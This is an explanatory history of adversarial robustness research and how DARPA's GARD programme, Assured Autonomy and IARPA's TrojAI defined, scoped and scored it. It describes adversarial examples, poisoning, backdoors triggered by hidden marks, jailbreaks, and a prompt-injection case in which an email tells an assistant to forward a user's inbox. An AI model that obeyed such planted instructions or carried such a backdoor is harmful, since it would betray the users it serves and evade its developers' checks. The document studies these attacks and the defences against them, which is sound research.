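# How funders and agencies have classified adversarial robustness research

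## What adversarial robustness is and how a funding call classifies it

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to behave correctly even when someone has chosen its inputs or training data to make it fail. Computer scientists have worked on the problem since at least 2004, when they studied it in spam filters. Interest grew sharply after 2014, once researchers had found that tiny changes to a photograph could make a neural network misidentify what was in it. The field now also covers chatbots that users talk into giving forbidden answers and software agents that strangers divert with planted instructions.

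Since 2019, defence agencies, standards bodies, philanthropies concerned with AI safety and government safety institutes have funded or organised adversarial robustness research, but they have not agreed on what kind of problem it is. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, defined robustness in 2019 as resistance to deception. NIST, the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. Other funders have focused on reliability, whether a model keeps to its developer's intentions, or how well safeguards hold up against misuse. A funder's definition determines which proposals it will consider, so it may also have shaped what researchers chose to study.

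### A panda and a cat

An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known one starts from a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) computed, for each value in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the error of an image classifier called GoogLeNet. They moved every value by 0.007 in the direction that increased the error, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. A person still sees the same panda, but the classifier went from 60% confidence in "panda" to 99% confidence in "gibbon" (figures as rounded in KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*).

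Their explanation was that many harmless changes add up. A linear model multiplies each of its *n* input values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size *m*, and an attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε*mn*. Each shift is too small to see, but the total grows with the number of values, and an image has a great many. On this account, neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. The weakness has persisted in models newer than GoogLeNet. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, tested through their ordinary browser interfaces, all described another altered panda picture as a dog.

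In a text example from *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), a fair coin is flipped 12 times and the first two flips are heads. The chance of at least 10 heads in total is 7/128, but a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek answered 7/32 when the problem included the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. The researchers found such sentences automatically, by having one language model rewrite questions until a second, cheaper one got them wrong. They then tried three of the sentences on DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that reasons step by step. Its error rate was 1.5% on the original problems and 4.5% with the additions, counting a problem as wrong if R1 failed with any of the three. According to the abstract, the cat sentence more than doubled the errors, but the detailed results appear to show that it caused no increase on R1 by itself. The most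 effective addition was a misleading hint ("Could the answer possibly be around 175?").

### Kinds of attack, and one thing that is not an attack

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, bases the field's oldest distinction on what the attacker can change. In an evasion attack, the attacker can alter only the inputs that a trained model receives in use, as in the panda and cat examples. In a poisoning attack, the attacker can corrupt the data or process by which developers train the model.

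Poisoning can make a model worse. It can also plant a backdoor (or trojan), hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a particular mark in the corner of an image. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the model passes them.

Distribution shift is a difference between training conditions and conditions of use that nobody caused on purpose, as when a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings has to work in a noisy street. It may produce the same symptom as evasion, a wrong and often confident answer to an unfamiliar input. But in evasion, an attacker searches for the inputs that do the most damage.

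Language models brought two more terms, jailbreak and prompt injection. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them by who is attacking. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for a bomb. In prompt injection, the user is honest and is usually the victim. Someone else diverts the model from the user's task by hiding instructions in material it reads, perhaps an email telling an automated assistant to forward the rest of the inbox. When the model is an agent, able to take actions as well as write, people also call this agent hijacking. Not everyone uses these terms the same way. Rajeev and colleagues, for instance, call a wrong answer to a maths problem a jailbreak, though developers don't train models to refuse such problems.

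### The worst-case objective

Ordinary training makes a model's average error small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out what a developer should make small instead if an attacker gets to alter each input first:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

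In the formula, *x* is an input, such as an image, and *y* is its correct label. The symbol δ is a change to the input, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make. *L* is the loss, a number that gets larger as the model's output on the altered input gets further from *y*. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are θ. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the permitted change that raises the loss the most for a given input and model. The symbol 𝔼 averages the resulting loss over examples drawn from 𝒟, the distribution of data on which the model is supposed to work. The outer minimum is the developer's problem, which is to find the θ that makes this average of worst cases as low as possible.

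Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it. Starting from a random point near the original input, their program takes a small step that raises the loss, moves the result back into *S* if it falls outside, and repeats. The developer then trains the model on the altered inputs with their original labels, a method called adversarial training. In 2017, a classifier of handwritten digits trained this way stayed above 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and a classifier of small colour photographs reached 46%.

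The formula is attractive because it guarantees that no permitted change will fool the model if the worst-case loss is close to zero. The guarantee does not cover changes outside *S*.

### Choosing the set means choosing the attacker

The mathematics does not determine what *S* should contain. For images, Mądry and colleagues let every pixel value change by up to a small fixed amount, and most work on defences at the time used a similar limit. This limit models a rather unusual attacker, who must start with an image someone else supplied and leave it looking almost unchanged.

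In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty papers that assumed an attacker who needs the change to be undetectable, many of which cited security as the reason. They looked for a real system with such an attacker and could not find a compelling example. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or add a border, as long as paying viewers can still follow the fight. Spammers write their messages from scratch and only need to get the advertisement across. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its camera. Each of these attackers has a different *S*, and the size of the change to a given image matters little to any of them.

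Road signs were the standard motivating example. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* reports that black and white stickers on a real stop sign caused a classifier to misread it in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

That 2017 experiment took skill and preparation. Gilmer and colleagues responded with a photograph of a stop sign that had been knocked down. Knocking down a sign is an attack that requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind also removes them.

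Gilmer and colleagues also tested what happens when an attacker makes changes outside the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier had withstood many attacks that stayed within its limit. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background pixels, without limit, the digit stayed legible but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled it, typically within about six tries.

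Adversarial training often reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs, so whether to defend a model at all depends partly on beliefs about attackers. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers of the specified kind appeared at least 7.1% of the time. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both this paper and the panda paper, partly disagreed. He thought that research on small changes could still be useful basic science, and that whether an error is easy to find and repeat matters a good deal for security, however rare such errors are among all possible inputs.

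Language models make the choice of *S* harder still. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the field is not making progress on these models. They point out that image researchers had to limit the attacker's changes because, if the attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is the right answer. Bomb instructions are forbidden whatever the prompt, so a jailbreak needs no such limit, and *S* grows to include any text. The loss is also hard to define, because nobody has a formula for "harmful", and researchers commonly ask another language model to judge. Rando and colleagues add that even the small-change problem for images remains largely unsolved, and they want scientific work to return to narrow problems with exact definitions. They record the reply that those problems were always toys and that researchers have at last turned to real attackers. That may well be right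 about motives, but it leaves funders without a reliable number for comparing defences.

### Two older lines of work

The security line of research began with spam. Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004 and object to colleagues who date it from work on neural networks ten years later. The early studies showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a message past a simple filter and leave it readable. Spammers were already misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones. In 2005 they began putting their text inside images, and when filters learned to extract the text, they covered the images with noise. Writers of malicious software did something similar under a tighter constraint, since their programs still had to run. They could add code that never executes, which changes how a file looks to a detector but not what the program does. All of this work involves an opponent with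 a purpose, and Biggio and Roli advise designers to simulate that opponent before releasing a system.

The safety line starts instead from accidents, which Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. Robustness to distribution shift was one of their five problems. Their running example was a cleaning robot that learns to clean factory floors and then uses the same harsh chemicals in an office, or meets an office pet for the first time and tries to wash it with soap. They wanted a model in unfamiliar conditions to perform well often and to recognise when it was performing badly. Attacks come up only near the end, under "Security" in a list of related topics. A footnote separates security from abuse, in which the criminal owns the AI system and uses it to attack others. *Bridging Distribution Shift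 and AI Safety* (2025) continues this line by matching particular causes of shift to particular safety problems.

The two lines of research soon overlapped, as when OpenAI presented adversarial examples as a good aspect of security to work on because they were "a concrete problem in AI safety". Carlini and colleagues later explained why one experiment can serve both purposes. Some researchers look for adversarial examples because they expect a real attacker. Others want to learn the worst a system can do, as one might test a self-driving car against hostile conditions without believing that anybody wants it to crash. The first motive fits a security framing, which is about hostile people attacking a system, while the second fits a safety framing, which is about harmful behaviour by the system, whether or not anyone provokes it.

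### Five means of classification

A funder has to turn these ideas into a solicitation, a document describing what research the funder will pay for and how it will judge proposals. A solicitation can classify research in five ways: by the failure it names, the work it excludes, the metric it sets for success, the budget or office that funds the research, and who may apply.

The failure a funder names determines which results it counts. The sentences that Rajeev and colleagues added to maths problems led to wrong answers and also made answers longer; with OpenAI's o1 model, about a quarter of responses ran to more than one and a half times their original length. A funder concerned with accuracy would count the wrong answers, while one concerned with the cost of running a service would count the long ones. A funder that had named harmful output as the failure would count neither.

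A funding call's exclusions can be more informative than its aims, because an aim such as "trustworthy AI" excludes almost nothing. In the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues defined their subject as accidents, which let them leave attacks to other researchers. A funder does the same when it declines to consider, say, natural shift or attacks by people who can inspect the model's parameters.

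There is better evidence that a metric influences what researchers work on. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the small-change measure began as a toy problem, chosen because it was easy to score, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other problems. The easy scoring attracted many papers. The best methods optimised the measure directly and did not seem to carry over. The scores were also unreliable, because a defence looks strong when tested with a weak attack, and later evaluations found 18 proposed defences less robust than first reported. A funder who adopts such a measure is likely to get work that improves scores on it, whatever else the funder requests in the solicitation.

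The funding office matters because the same experiment can fall under a military programme, a basic science budget or a portfolio of safety grants. In each, it competes against different proposals, and reviewers have different ideas of what makes a result useful. The wording of a call may not show these differences, which is a reason to read budgets and grant records as well.

A funding call's eligibility rules determine what equipment and model access the researchers have. A rigorous backdoor experiment compares a poisoned model with a clean one, and Rando and colleagues note that training a large language model once can cost millions of dollars. Many leading models are also closed to outsiders, and their developers change them without notice. If a funder asks for work on backdoors in the largest models but admits only university groups and gives them no extra computing power, it will mostly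 receive studies of small models.

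## 2019: DARPA defines robustness as resistance to deception

In February 2019, DARPA invited research groups to apply for a four-year programme on defending machine learning systems against attack. The solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), said the programme would cover "deception attacks that induce incorrect behavior in ML systems by manipulating their inputs". Inputs included training data, so the programme covered both poisoning and evasion, but it excluded failures that occurred without an attack.

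DARPA presented the programme to the public as a matter of safety. Its press announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), came out six days before the solicitation. It used the familiar example of a self-driving car that misreads an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit and drives past it. DARPA called this an "acute safety challenge". Hava Siegelmann, the programme manager, said that machine learning must be "safe and incapable of being deceived". Almost three years later, DARPA (2021) still described GARD as a way to get ahead of a "safety challenge".

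In these announcements, "safety" refers to the consequences of an attack, such as a crash. GARD would still study only failures caused by attacks. A stop sign blown down by the wind can lead to the same crash, but DARPA dealt with such failures in other programmes.

### Why DARPA wanted a new kind of defence

DARPA was pessimistic about the field. Researchers had already proposed dozens of attacks and defences, and new attacks kept getting past the defences. Some theoretical work suggested that deep neural networks would always be open to attack. DARPA saw promise in adversarial training, but the method was slow and gave no protection against input changes outside the set used in training.

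GARD therefore had three objectives: to develop a theory of what makes a system defensible, to create defences that hold against broad classes of attack, and to build a way of testing which defence works best in a given situation with given resources. DARPA would not fund defences against one specific attack. It was open to ideas from any source and suggested the immune system as a model, but added that resemblance to biology would earn no credit by itself.

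DARPA set the third objective because it thought the usual measures of robustness were too simple to be of much use for security. It wanted tests based on realistic scenarios, each with its own threat model and its own limits on attacker and defender. The year before, Gilmer and colleagues had similarly argued that anyone who cites security as the reason for studying a set of rules for attacker and defender should supply at least one realistic case in which those rules apply.

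DARPA's long list of things to vary between scenarios includes what the attacker knows, whether the attack comes during training or use, whether it is digital or physical, and how much computing power each side has. The list omits whether the attacker has to start from an input someone else supplied or can make one from scratch, a distinction that Gilmer and colleagues considered basic. The government's evaluator could still have written this distinction into a particular scenario.

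### Two technical areas and three phases

DARPA divided the work into two technical areas. Technical Area 1 covered theory and defences, and DARPA expected to make several awards in it. Technical Area 2 was a single award to build a testbed, the software that would run attacks against the defences. (GARD researchers later released a testbed called Armory to the public, according to DARPA's *GARD* web page.) No organisation could hold awards in both areas, so no team would build the test for its own defence. DARPA would separately recruit a government evaluator to devise the scenarios and conduct the evaluations.

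The programme was to last 48 months. Phase 1 (12 months) would cover single sensors, such as one camera. Phase 2 (18 months) would add backdoor attacks and systems that combine several sensors of the same type. Phase 3 (18 months) would cover systems that combine different types of sensor, such as a camera and a microphone, and defences that adapt to an attack or collect more data. Each phase would include at least one test in the physical world. Most earlier research had altered image files, and DARPA pointed out that a defence designed for tampered files may be useless if the attacker puts stickers on the object in front of the camera.

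Attackers in the tests would also know different amounts about the model:

- In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including all its parameters.
- In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs.
- In a blind attack, the attacker knows little about the model and cannot query it, and so may develop the attack on some other model and hope that it transfers.

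DARPA included blind attacks, which researchers had seldom studied, because these attacks defeat any defence that only hides the model. The programme would make the attackers stronger by adding black-box attacks in Phase 2 and white-box attacks in Phase 3.

DARPA required every team developing defences to work on still images and on audio, video or both. The image work had to use datasets on the scale of ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. DARPA's reason was that the field knew little about attacks on anything except still images, and had often used image datasets too simple to be a real test. The audio work would start with tasks such as identifying which of 20 people with the same language and accent was speaking. DARPA wrote that nobody had yet published a physical attack on an audio system. That seems to have been an oversight, as Gilmer and colleagues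 had cited an experiment in which devices obeyed voice commands that human listeners could not understand.

DARPA listed text only as an optional extra, alongside infrared and lidar (which measures distance with a laser), so a team could complete the programme without testing a language model.

DARPA accepted applications from universities, companies and non-profit organisations, including foreign ones that complied with security and export rules. Government laboratories could apply only if they showed that the private sector could not do the same work. DARPA expected most of the research to count as fundamental, so teams could publish those results freely.

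### No new attacks

DARPA also barred the teams from inventing attacks. GARD would "rely exclusively on published attacks" to develop and evaluate defences. The solicitation gives no reason. If a project needed more attacks than had been published, the government would negotiate a change to the project's terms. The testbed team would add attacks as other researchers published them and adapt them to the scenarios, for instance by turning a digital attack into a physical one.

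This rule limits what a good test result can prove. Gilmer and colleagues had explained that the defender has a considerable advantage if the attacker must choose a method first. An attack that ignores the defender's model produces inputs with a fixed statistical pattern, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. Several methods of detecting adversarial examples looked effective under these conditions, but the security researchers Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then broke many of them.

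GARD was stricter than that, since a published white-box attack recalculates its changes for each model it is used on. But a new defence often has its own weakness, which an attacker can find only by studying that defence and designing an attack for it. As written, the rule left this work to researchers outside the programme, whose attacks the testbed team could use only after they were published.

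### What DARPA excluded, and why

The solicitation has a section headed "Out of Scope", with a short reason for each exclusion.

DARPA's GARD programme excluded data theft and attacks on privacy, including model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct its training data. DARPA excluded them because GARD was defined around attacks that make models behave incorrectly, and a model can leak its training data even when all its answers are right. Research on privacy attacks may have fitted better at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) linked to a report that IARPA was looking for ways to protect information about the individuals in a training dataset.

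GARD covered weaknesses that come from the machine learning model itself, so it excluded ordinary cybersecurity. If someone breaks into a server and replaces the model, the weakness is in the server. DARPA thought other programmes could better handle conventional security analysis of systems that "happen to use ML".

DARPA also excluded methods that only detect attacks, though it was willing to fund detection as part of a defence, such as early detection that could let a system shut off further input. DARPA objected that detection "does not fully address the problem". This is reasonable for a self-driving car, which still has to decide what to do at the junction after recognising that someone has tampered with the sign.

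DARPA also excluded military and other government systems from GARD, along with any extension to military datasets. It described GARD as basic research into machine learning under general assumptions about attackers, and the test scenarios would not imitate any particular military system. The exclusion probably had a practical benefit too, because DARPA reserved the right to restrict publication of work that might reveal how military systems perform, and research on public datasets would seldom raise that issue.

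DARPA also excluded game theory, AI strategy and models of agents, which it considered large subjects that belonged in other programmes. It would accept methods from these subjects if an applicant could show that the methods helped with deception attacks.

### The problem with excluding noise

The remaining exclusion, "general noise robustness", is harder to reconcile with the rest of the solicitation. In the introduction, nine pages earlier, DARPA wrote that GARD should also make advanced systems "robust to the perturbations encountered in real-world operation". Many of these, such as rain, glare and a dirty lens, occur without an attacker. DARPA may have meant only physical attacks, or the changes in light and viewing angle that come with any physical test, but it did not explain.

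DARPA made the exclusion because an input that fools a model may be so unlikely to arise from random noise that an engineer can ignore it, yet an attacker may be able to produce it every time.

A paper from the previous month complicates this reasoning. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that errors in noise and adversarial examples are two signs of the same underlying fault. Their argument starts with a linear model, which separates right answers from wrong ones with a flat boundary. Suppose that someone makes many noisy copies of an image by shifting each of its values at random, with standard deviation σ, and that the model gets a fraction μ of the copies wrong. The distance *d* from the original image to the nearest error is then

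$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.1 and the model gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noisy copies themselves are much further off. A small colour photograph of the kind that researchers often use has 3,072 values, and a typical noisy copy of it lies σ√3072, or about 5.54, from the original. So the model is right about 99% of images at a distance of 5.54, but there is an error more than 20 times closer. Random noise mostly moves an image sideways relative to the boundary, whereas an attacker heads straight for it.

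Ford and colleagues found that several image classifiers came close to the formula, even though neural networks do not have flat boundaries. Adversarial training also made a model better at handling noise, and training on noisy images moved the nearest adversarial example further away. They recommended that developers of defences also test them on noisy and otherwise corrupted images. Such a test could distinguish a defence that works from one that only disrupts the calculation an attacker uses to search for errors.

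The formula supports DARPA's decision not to use noise as a test. To move the nearest error from a distance of 0.23 to 0.5, the error rate in the same noise would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10 million, and measuring a rate that low would take tens of millions of noisy images. A good score on an ordinary noise test is therefore weak evidence of security. But DARPA also excluded research on noise, and the paper is evidence against that decision. If the two kinds of error have one cause, a method that reduces errors in noise may be a good way to resist attack. However, the evidence concerns small changes spread across an image, so it is less applicable to stickers or poisoned training data, which GARD also covered.

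### How DARPA would score a defence

DARPA based its main metrics on four measurements of accuracy, the fraction of inputs that a system gets right:

- *N* is the accuracy of a system with no defence when nobody is attacking it.
- *P* is the accuracy of the same system under attack.
- *B* is its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, the baseline. DARPA gave Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training as an example.
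- *M* is its accuracy under attack with the new defence.

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) and the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) are then

$$\mathrm{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

DFOM is the share of lost accuracy that the new defence restores. DIBD compares the accuracy the new defence restores with the amount the baseline restores.

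Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time normally and 10% of the time under attack. An existing defence raises accuracy under attack to 30%, and a new one raises it to 50%. Then *N* = 0.90, *P* = 0.10, *B* = 0.30 and *M* = 0.50. The attack removes 80 percentage points of accuracy and the new defence restores 40 of them, so DFOM is 0.40/0.80 = 0.5. The existing defence restores 20 points, so DIBD is 0.40/0.20 = 2.

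DARPA set targets for each phase. The table lists those for images, with the accuracy under attack that this classifier would need to meet them.

| Phase | DFOM target | Accuracy needed | DIBD target | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.3 | above 34% | above 1.3 | above 36% |
| 2 | above 0.7 | above 66% | above 2 | above 50% |
| 3 | above 0.95 | above 86% | above 3 | above 70% |

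With 50% accuracy, the new defence passes Phase 1 comfortably. It falls well short of the Phase 2 target for DFOM and just misses the DIBD target of more than 2. By the end of Phase 3, the classifier would need more than 86% accuracy under attack, close to its 90% accuracy without an attack. This target was very ambitious. Two years earlier, Mądry and colleagues' classifier of small colour photographs had reached 46% against strong attacks, and GARD would use larger images and more varied attacks.

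For sound and video, the DFOM targets were the same, but DIBD had to exceed 10 in Phase 2 and 100 in Phase 3. DFOM cannot go much above 1, because a defence can hardly do better than restore all the accuracy lost to an attack. DIBD can therefore exceed 100 only if the baseline restores less than 1% of the lost accuracy, which in the example would be less than 0.8 of a percentage point. DARPA evidently expected existing defences for sound and video to be almost ineffective.

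Dividing by such a small number also makes the score unstable. If the baseline restores 0.4 points in one test and 0.8 in the next, DIBD halves even though the new defence performed equally well in both. And if anyone found a moderately good baseline, no defence could reach the target.

The rule for combining results is also unclear. DARPA wanted the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of scores from random samples of inputs, which may have meant that nine in ten samples had to reach the target or that only the best tenth had to.

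### Failures that the metrics miss

None of the four measurements covers how the defended system performs when nobody is attacking it. *N* is measured on the system without a defence. If the new defence in the example reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs from 90% to 60%, it would still score 0.5 and 2. This is a serious omission because adversarial training was the leading defence and often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

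The metrics also don't count failures that exist without an attack. If a sign reader gets only 60% of signs right in fog, *N* is 0.60, and a defence that keeps accuracy at 60% under attack gets a perfect DFOM of 1. The score gives a team no incentive to make the sign reader work better in fog.

*M* depends on the attack used in the test, so a weak attack makes a defence look strong. DARPA warned that another quantity it listed, *N* − *M*, "can be gamed by use of a weak attack and weak defense". But DFOM has much the same weakness, and the ban on new attacks made that weakness more of a concern.

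Accuracy also counts all errors equally. Mistaking a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign counts the same as mistaking it for a give-way sign, though only the first error is likely to send a car through a junction at that speed. Accuracy also misses some failures. If a user talks a chatbot into giving correct instructions for a bomb, its answer is still accurate. To score a jailbreak with DFOM, an evaluator would first have to judge that the system should have refused.

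DARPA anticipated some of these problems. It called robustness "an inherently multi-objective problem" and listed other measures, including false alarms, the number of queries an attacker needs, computing time and energy use. Individual scenarios could penalise some errors more than others, and Phase 3 was to put more weight on attacks designed to produce one particular wrong answer. The evaluators would consider all this when judging whether a team had met its goals, but only DFOM and DIBD had numerical targets, which gave teams a reason to concentrate on them.

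### The budget and the programme next door

DARPA funded GARD from its basic research budget. The *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) for that budget lists GARD under the Math and Computer Sciences project, with $6.1 million for fiscal 2019 and a request for $17.244 million for fiscal 2020. The request was about 8% of the project's total. The 2019 money was for identifying the causes of vulnerability and developing metrics, and work on building defences and the testbed would start in 2020.

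The project's other programmes included work on common-sense reasoning and on modelling human societies. DARPA also had a Cyber Security project, for which it requested $258.85 million in its applied research budget, but it did not put GARD there, which is consistent with the exclusion of ordinary cybersecurity. DARPA saw attackers as the threat but treated the weakness they exploit as a scientific question about how machines learn.

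GARD also drew on research that did not involve attackers. According to the 2019 budget, it expanded on technical challenges from an earlier programme, Lifelong Learning Machines. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) describes that programme as an effort to build machines that keep learning in the field, because existing ones had trouble with changes of mission and "unexpected deviations in the data". GARD dealt with deviations that someone causes on purpose.

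DARPA still funded work on distribution shift, but under other names. One was Learning with Less Labels, a programme in the same project as GARD, with a 2020 budget request of $14.5 million. Its main aim was to train models with fewer hand-labelled examples, but DARPA also planned to develop algorithms that could tolerate differences between their training data and the data they were later used on.

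The main programme for failures not caused by an attacker was Assured Autonomy, which DARPA (2017) had announced eighteen months before GARD. It was for vehicles that learn, such as driverless cars and drones. Existing safety standards mostly assume that a human is involved and that a system stops changing once it is in service. Road testing would take far too long to show that a driverless car has no more accidents than a human driver. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing for applicants, cited a RAND Corporation estimate of 11 billion miles of driving, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation is quicker but gives little confidence about rare disasters.

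Sandeep Neema, who managed the programme, wanted to build on the assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe in which evidence supports each claim. For a system that learns, some of the evidence holds only under certain conditions, such as surroundings that still resemble the training data. Engineers would prove what they could during design. Monitors on the vehicle would check whether the conditions still held, including by detecting distribution shift, and software would re-evaluate the safety argument as those conditions changed. DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a synopsis from the Defense Department's testing office, calls this "continual assurance" and applies it to both the safety and the correct functioning of the system.

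The two programmes measured success differently. For Assured Autonomy, Neema suggested targets such as reducing the number of physical trials a thousandfold, from the 10,000 to 100,000 then needed, and keeping the monitors' computing overhead below 10% of the system's normal load. None of these example targets concerned accuracy under attack. Applicants were to propose metrics suited to their own methods.

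Assured Autonomy was also closer to military use. It was an applied research program, and DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) for that category includes plans to try the program's methods on vehicles of interest to the Defense Department, which GARD's rules did not allow. Assured Autonomy received $15.7 million in fiscal 2018 and $17.52 million in 2019, and DARPA requested $25.55 million for 2020, almost 50% more than it requested for GARD. GARD was therefore far from DARPA's only investment in reliable machine learning. The larger request does not prove that DARPA cared more about accidents than attacks, since Assured Autonomy was further along and applied work with vehicles tends to be expensive.

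The boundary between attack and accident was not always so clear. In a 2017 briefing, Neema described the goal as guaranteeing safety in "adversarial environments", while the 2019 budget used the phrase "uncertain environments". One of his examples was an unmanned ship that must obey collision-avoidance rules while following another vessel that is trying to get away. The other vessel is an opponent, but it isn't necessarily feeding the ship false data.

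DARPA made a similar distinction across its whole AI portfolio. Its *AI Next Campaign*, which describes an investment of more than $2 billion announced in September 2018, has separate headings for "Robust AI" and "Adversarial AI". Robust AI covers failures that are still poorly understood and the need for reliable performance in the field. Adversarial AI covers inputs that fool a model, corrupted training data and cyberattacks on the software. GARD addressed the first two of these adversarial problems but not cyberattacks.

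A group that agreed with Ford and colleagues could have applied to GARD with a method for resisting attacks or to Assured Autonomy with a method for coping with unfamiliar conditions, and the method might well have been the same. But GARD's numerical targets did not measure how well it handled ordinary noise, and Neema's suggested targets omitted resistance to attacks.

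## 2020 to 2026: What the defence and intelligence programmes produced and what followed

GARD's most visible products were tools for testing defences. In December 2021, DARPA announced that researchers on the programme had publicly released a testbed, a software library, a dataset and training materials. By then IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, was running TrojAI, a separate programme on backdoors. DARPA later started two more programmes on matters GARD had left out. AIQ, begun in 2024, looks for ways to predict what an AI model can do, and SABER, begun in 2025, pays teams to attack military AI systems in field exercises.

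### GARD's tools and who made them

The testbed, Armory, runs known attacks against a defence in a chosen scenario, and researchers can alter the scenario and repeat the test. It relies on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an existing library of attacks and defences that GARD paid to extend. Bruce Draper, who had taken over as programme manager, said in the Open Source Initiative's podcast interview *How to secure AI systems* that ART was for people who build AI systems and Armory was for people who test them, including systems their organisation has bought from someone else.

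GARD had about 15 partners, according to Draper. Universities developed most of the algorithms that went into the ART library. IBM, which took part through its team in Ireland, was one of the library's main developers. IBM, MITRE and Two Six Technologies did most of the work on testing, and MITRE also supplied datasets. One of these, APRICOT, is for testing whether printed patches in a real scene can fool an object detector, a system that locates and names the things in a picture. It let other researchers repeat a physical test without staging it again.

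Google Research contributed tutorials and a set of "test dummies", defences that were already known to be broken. Each dummy represents a common idea for a defence, and researchers practise by working out why it fails. DARPA explained that developers often believed a defence would work against a wide range of attacks, then found that a small variation defeated it. GARD's teams could use only published attacks, but a new defence usually has faults of its own that no published attack was designed to find. Practising on the dummies partly made up for this weakness in GARD's design by better preparing researchers to look for those faults.

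ART is also broader than GARD was. DARPA had excluded data theft and attacks on privacy from the programme, but the library covers extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers, and inference, in which an attacker learns about the model's training data.

Draper had a military reason for giving all this away. If most of the cars in a city drove themselves, he said, an enemy could paralyse the city by making them crash, without attacking a military target. He therefore wanted civilian systems to have the best current defences, and developers everywhere to use the same library so that they could adopt each new defence quickly. He did not expect anyone to find one defence that would work forever, despite the word "Guaranteeing" in the programme's name.

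### The end of GARD

The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, as DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said DARPA had passed some of the programme's tools to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which the Pentagon created in 2022 to speed up its adoption of AI. That office could adapt them to military systems, which GARD's researchers had not been allowed to work on.

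Turek also said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks. That phrase only compares them with other defences, and the best available defence could still restore only half of the lost accuracy, far short of GARD's final target of more than 95%. Neither Turek's reported remarks nor DARPA's 2021 announcement includes a score on either of the programme's two main metrics, so neither shows whether any team met the targets.

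### TrojAI makes backdoor detection a separate problem

DARPA had planned to add backdoors in GARD's second phase, as one more kind of attack that a defended system should withstand. IARPA devoted its whole TrojAI programme to them, and began with the question of whether the buyer of a finished model can find out if someone has planted a backdoor in it. IARPA presented the idea to possible applicants in February 2019, the same month DARPA published the GARD solicitation, and work began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) gives the fullest account. It is an insiders' assessment, since its writers include IARPA's programme manager, the evaluators and the research teams.

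TrojAI's threat model was based on how organisations acquire AI. A buyer gets a model from a contractor or a public website and usually cannot see the training data or watch the training. IARPA therefore excluded all but limited work on methods that search a dataset for poisoned examples. It also excluded backdoors built into the structure of a network, because a buyer can compare the structure with the published design. It wanted detectors to work automatically, which ruled out having a person judge a model by studying its inputs and outputs.

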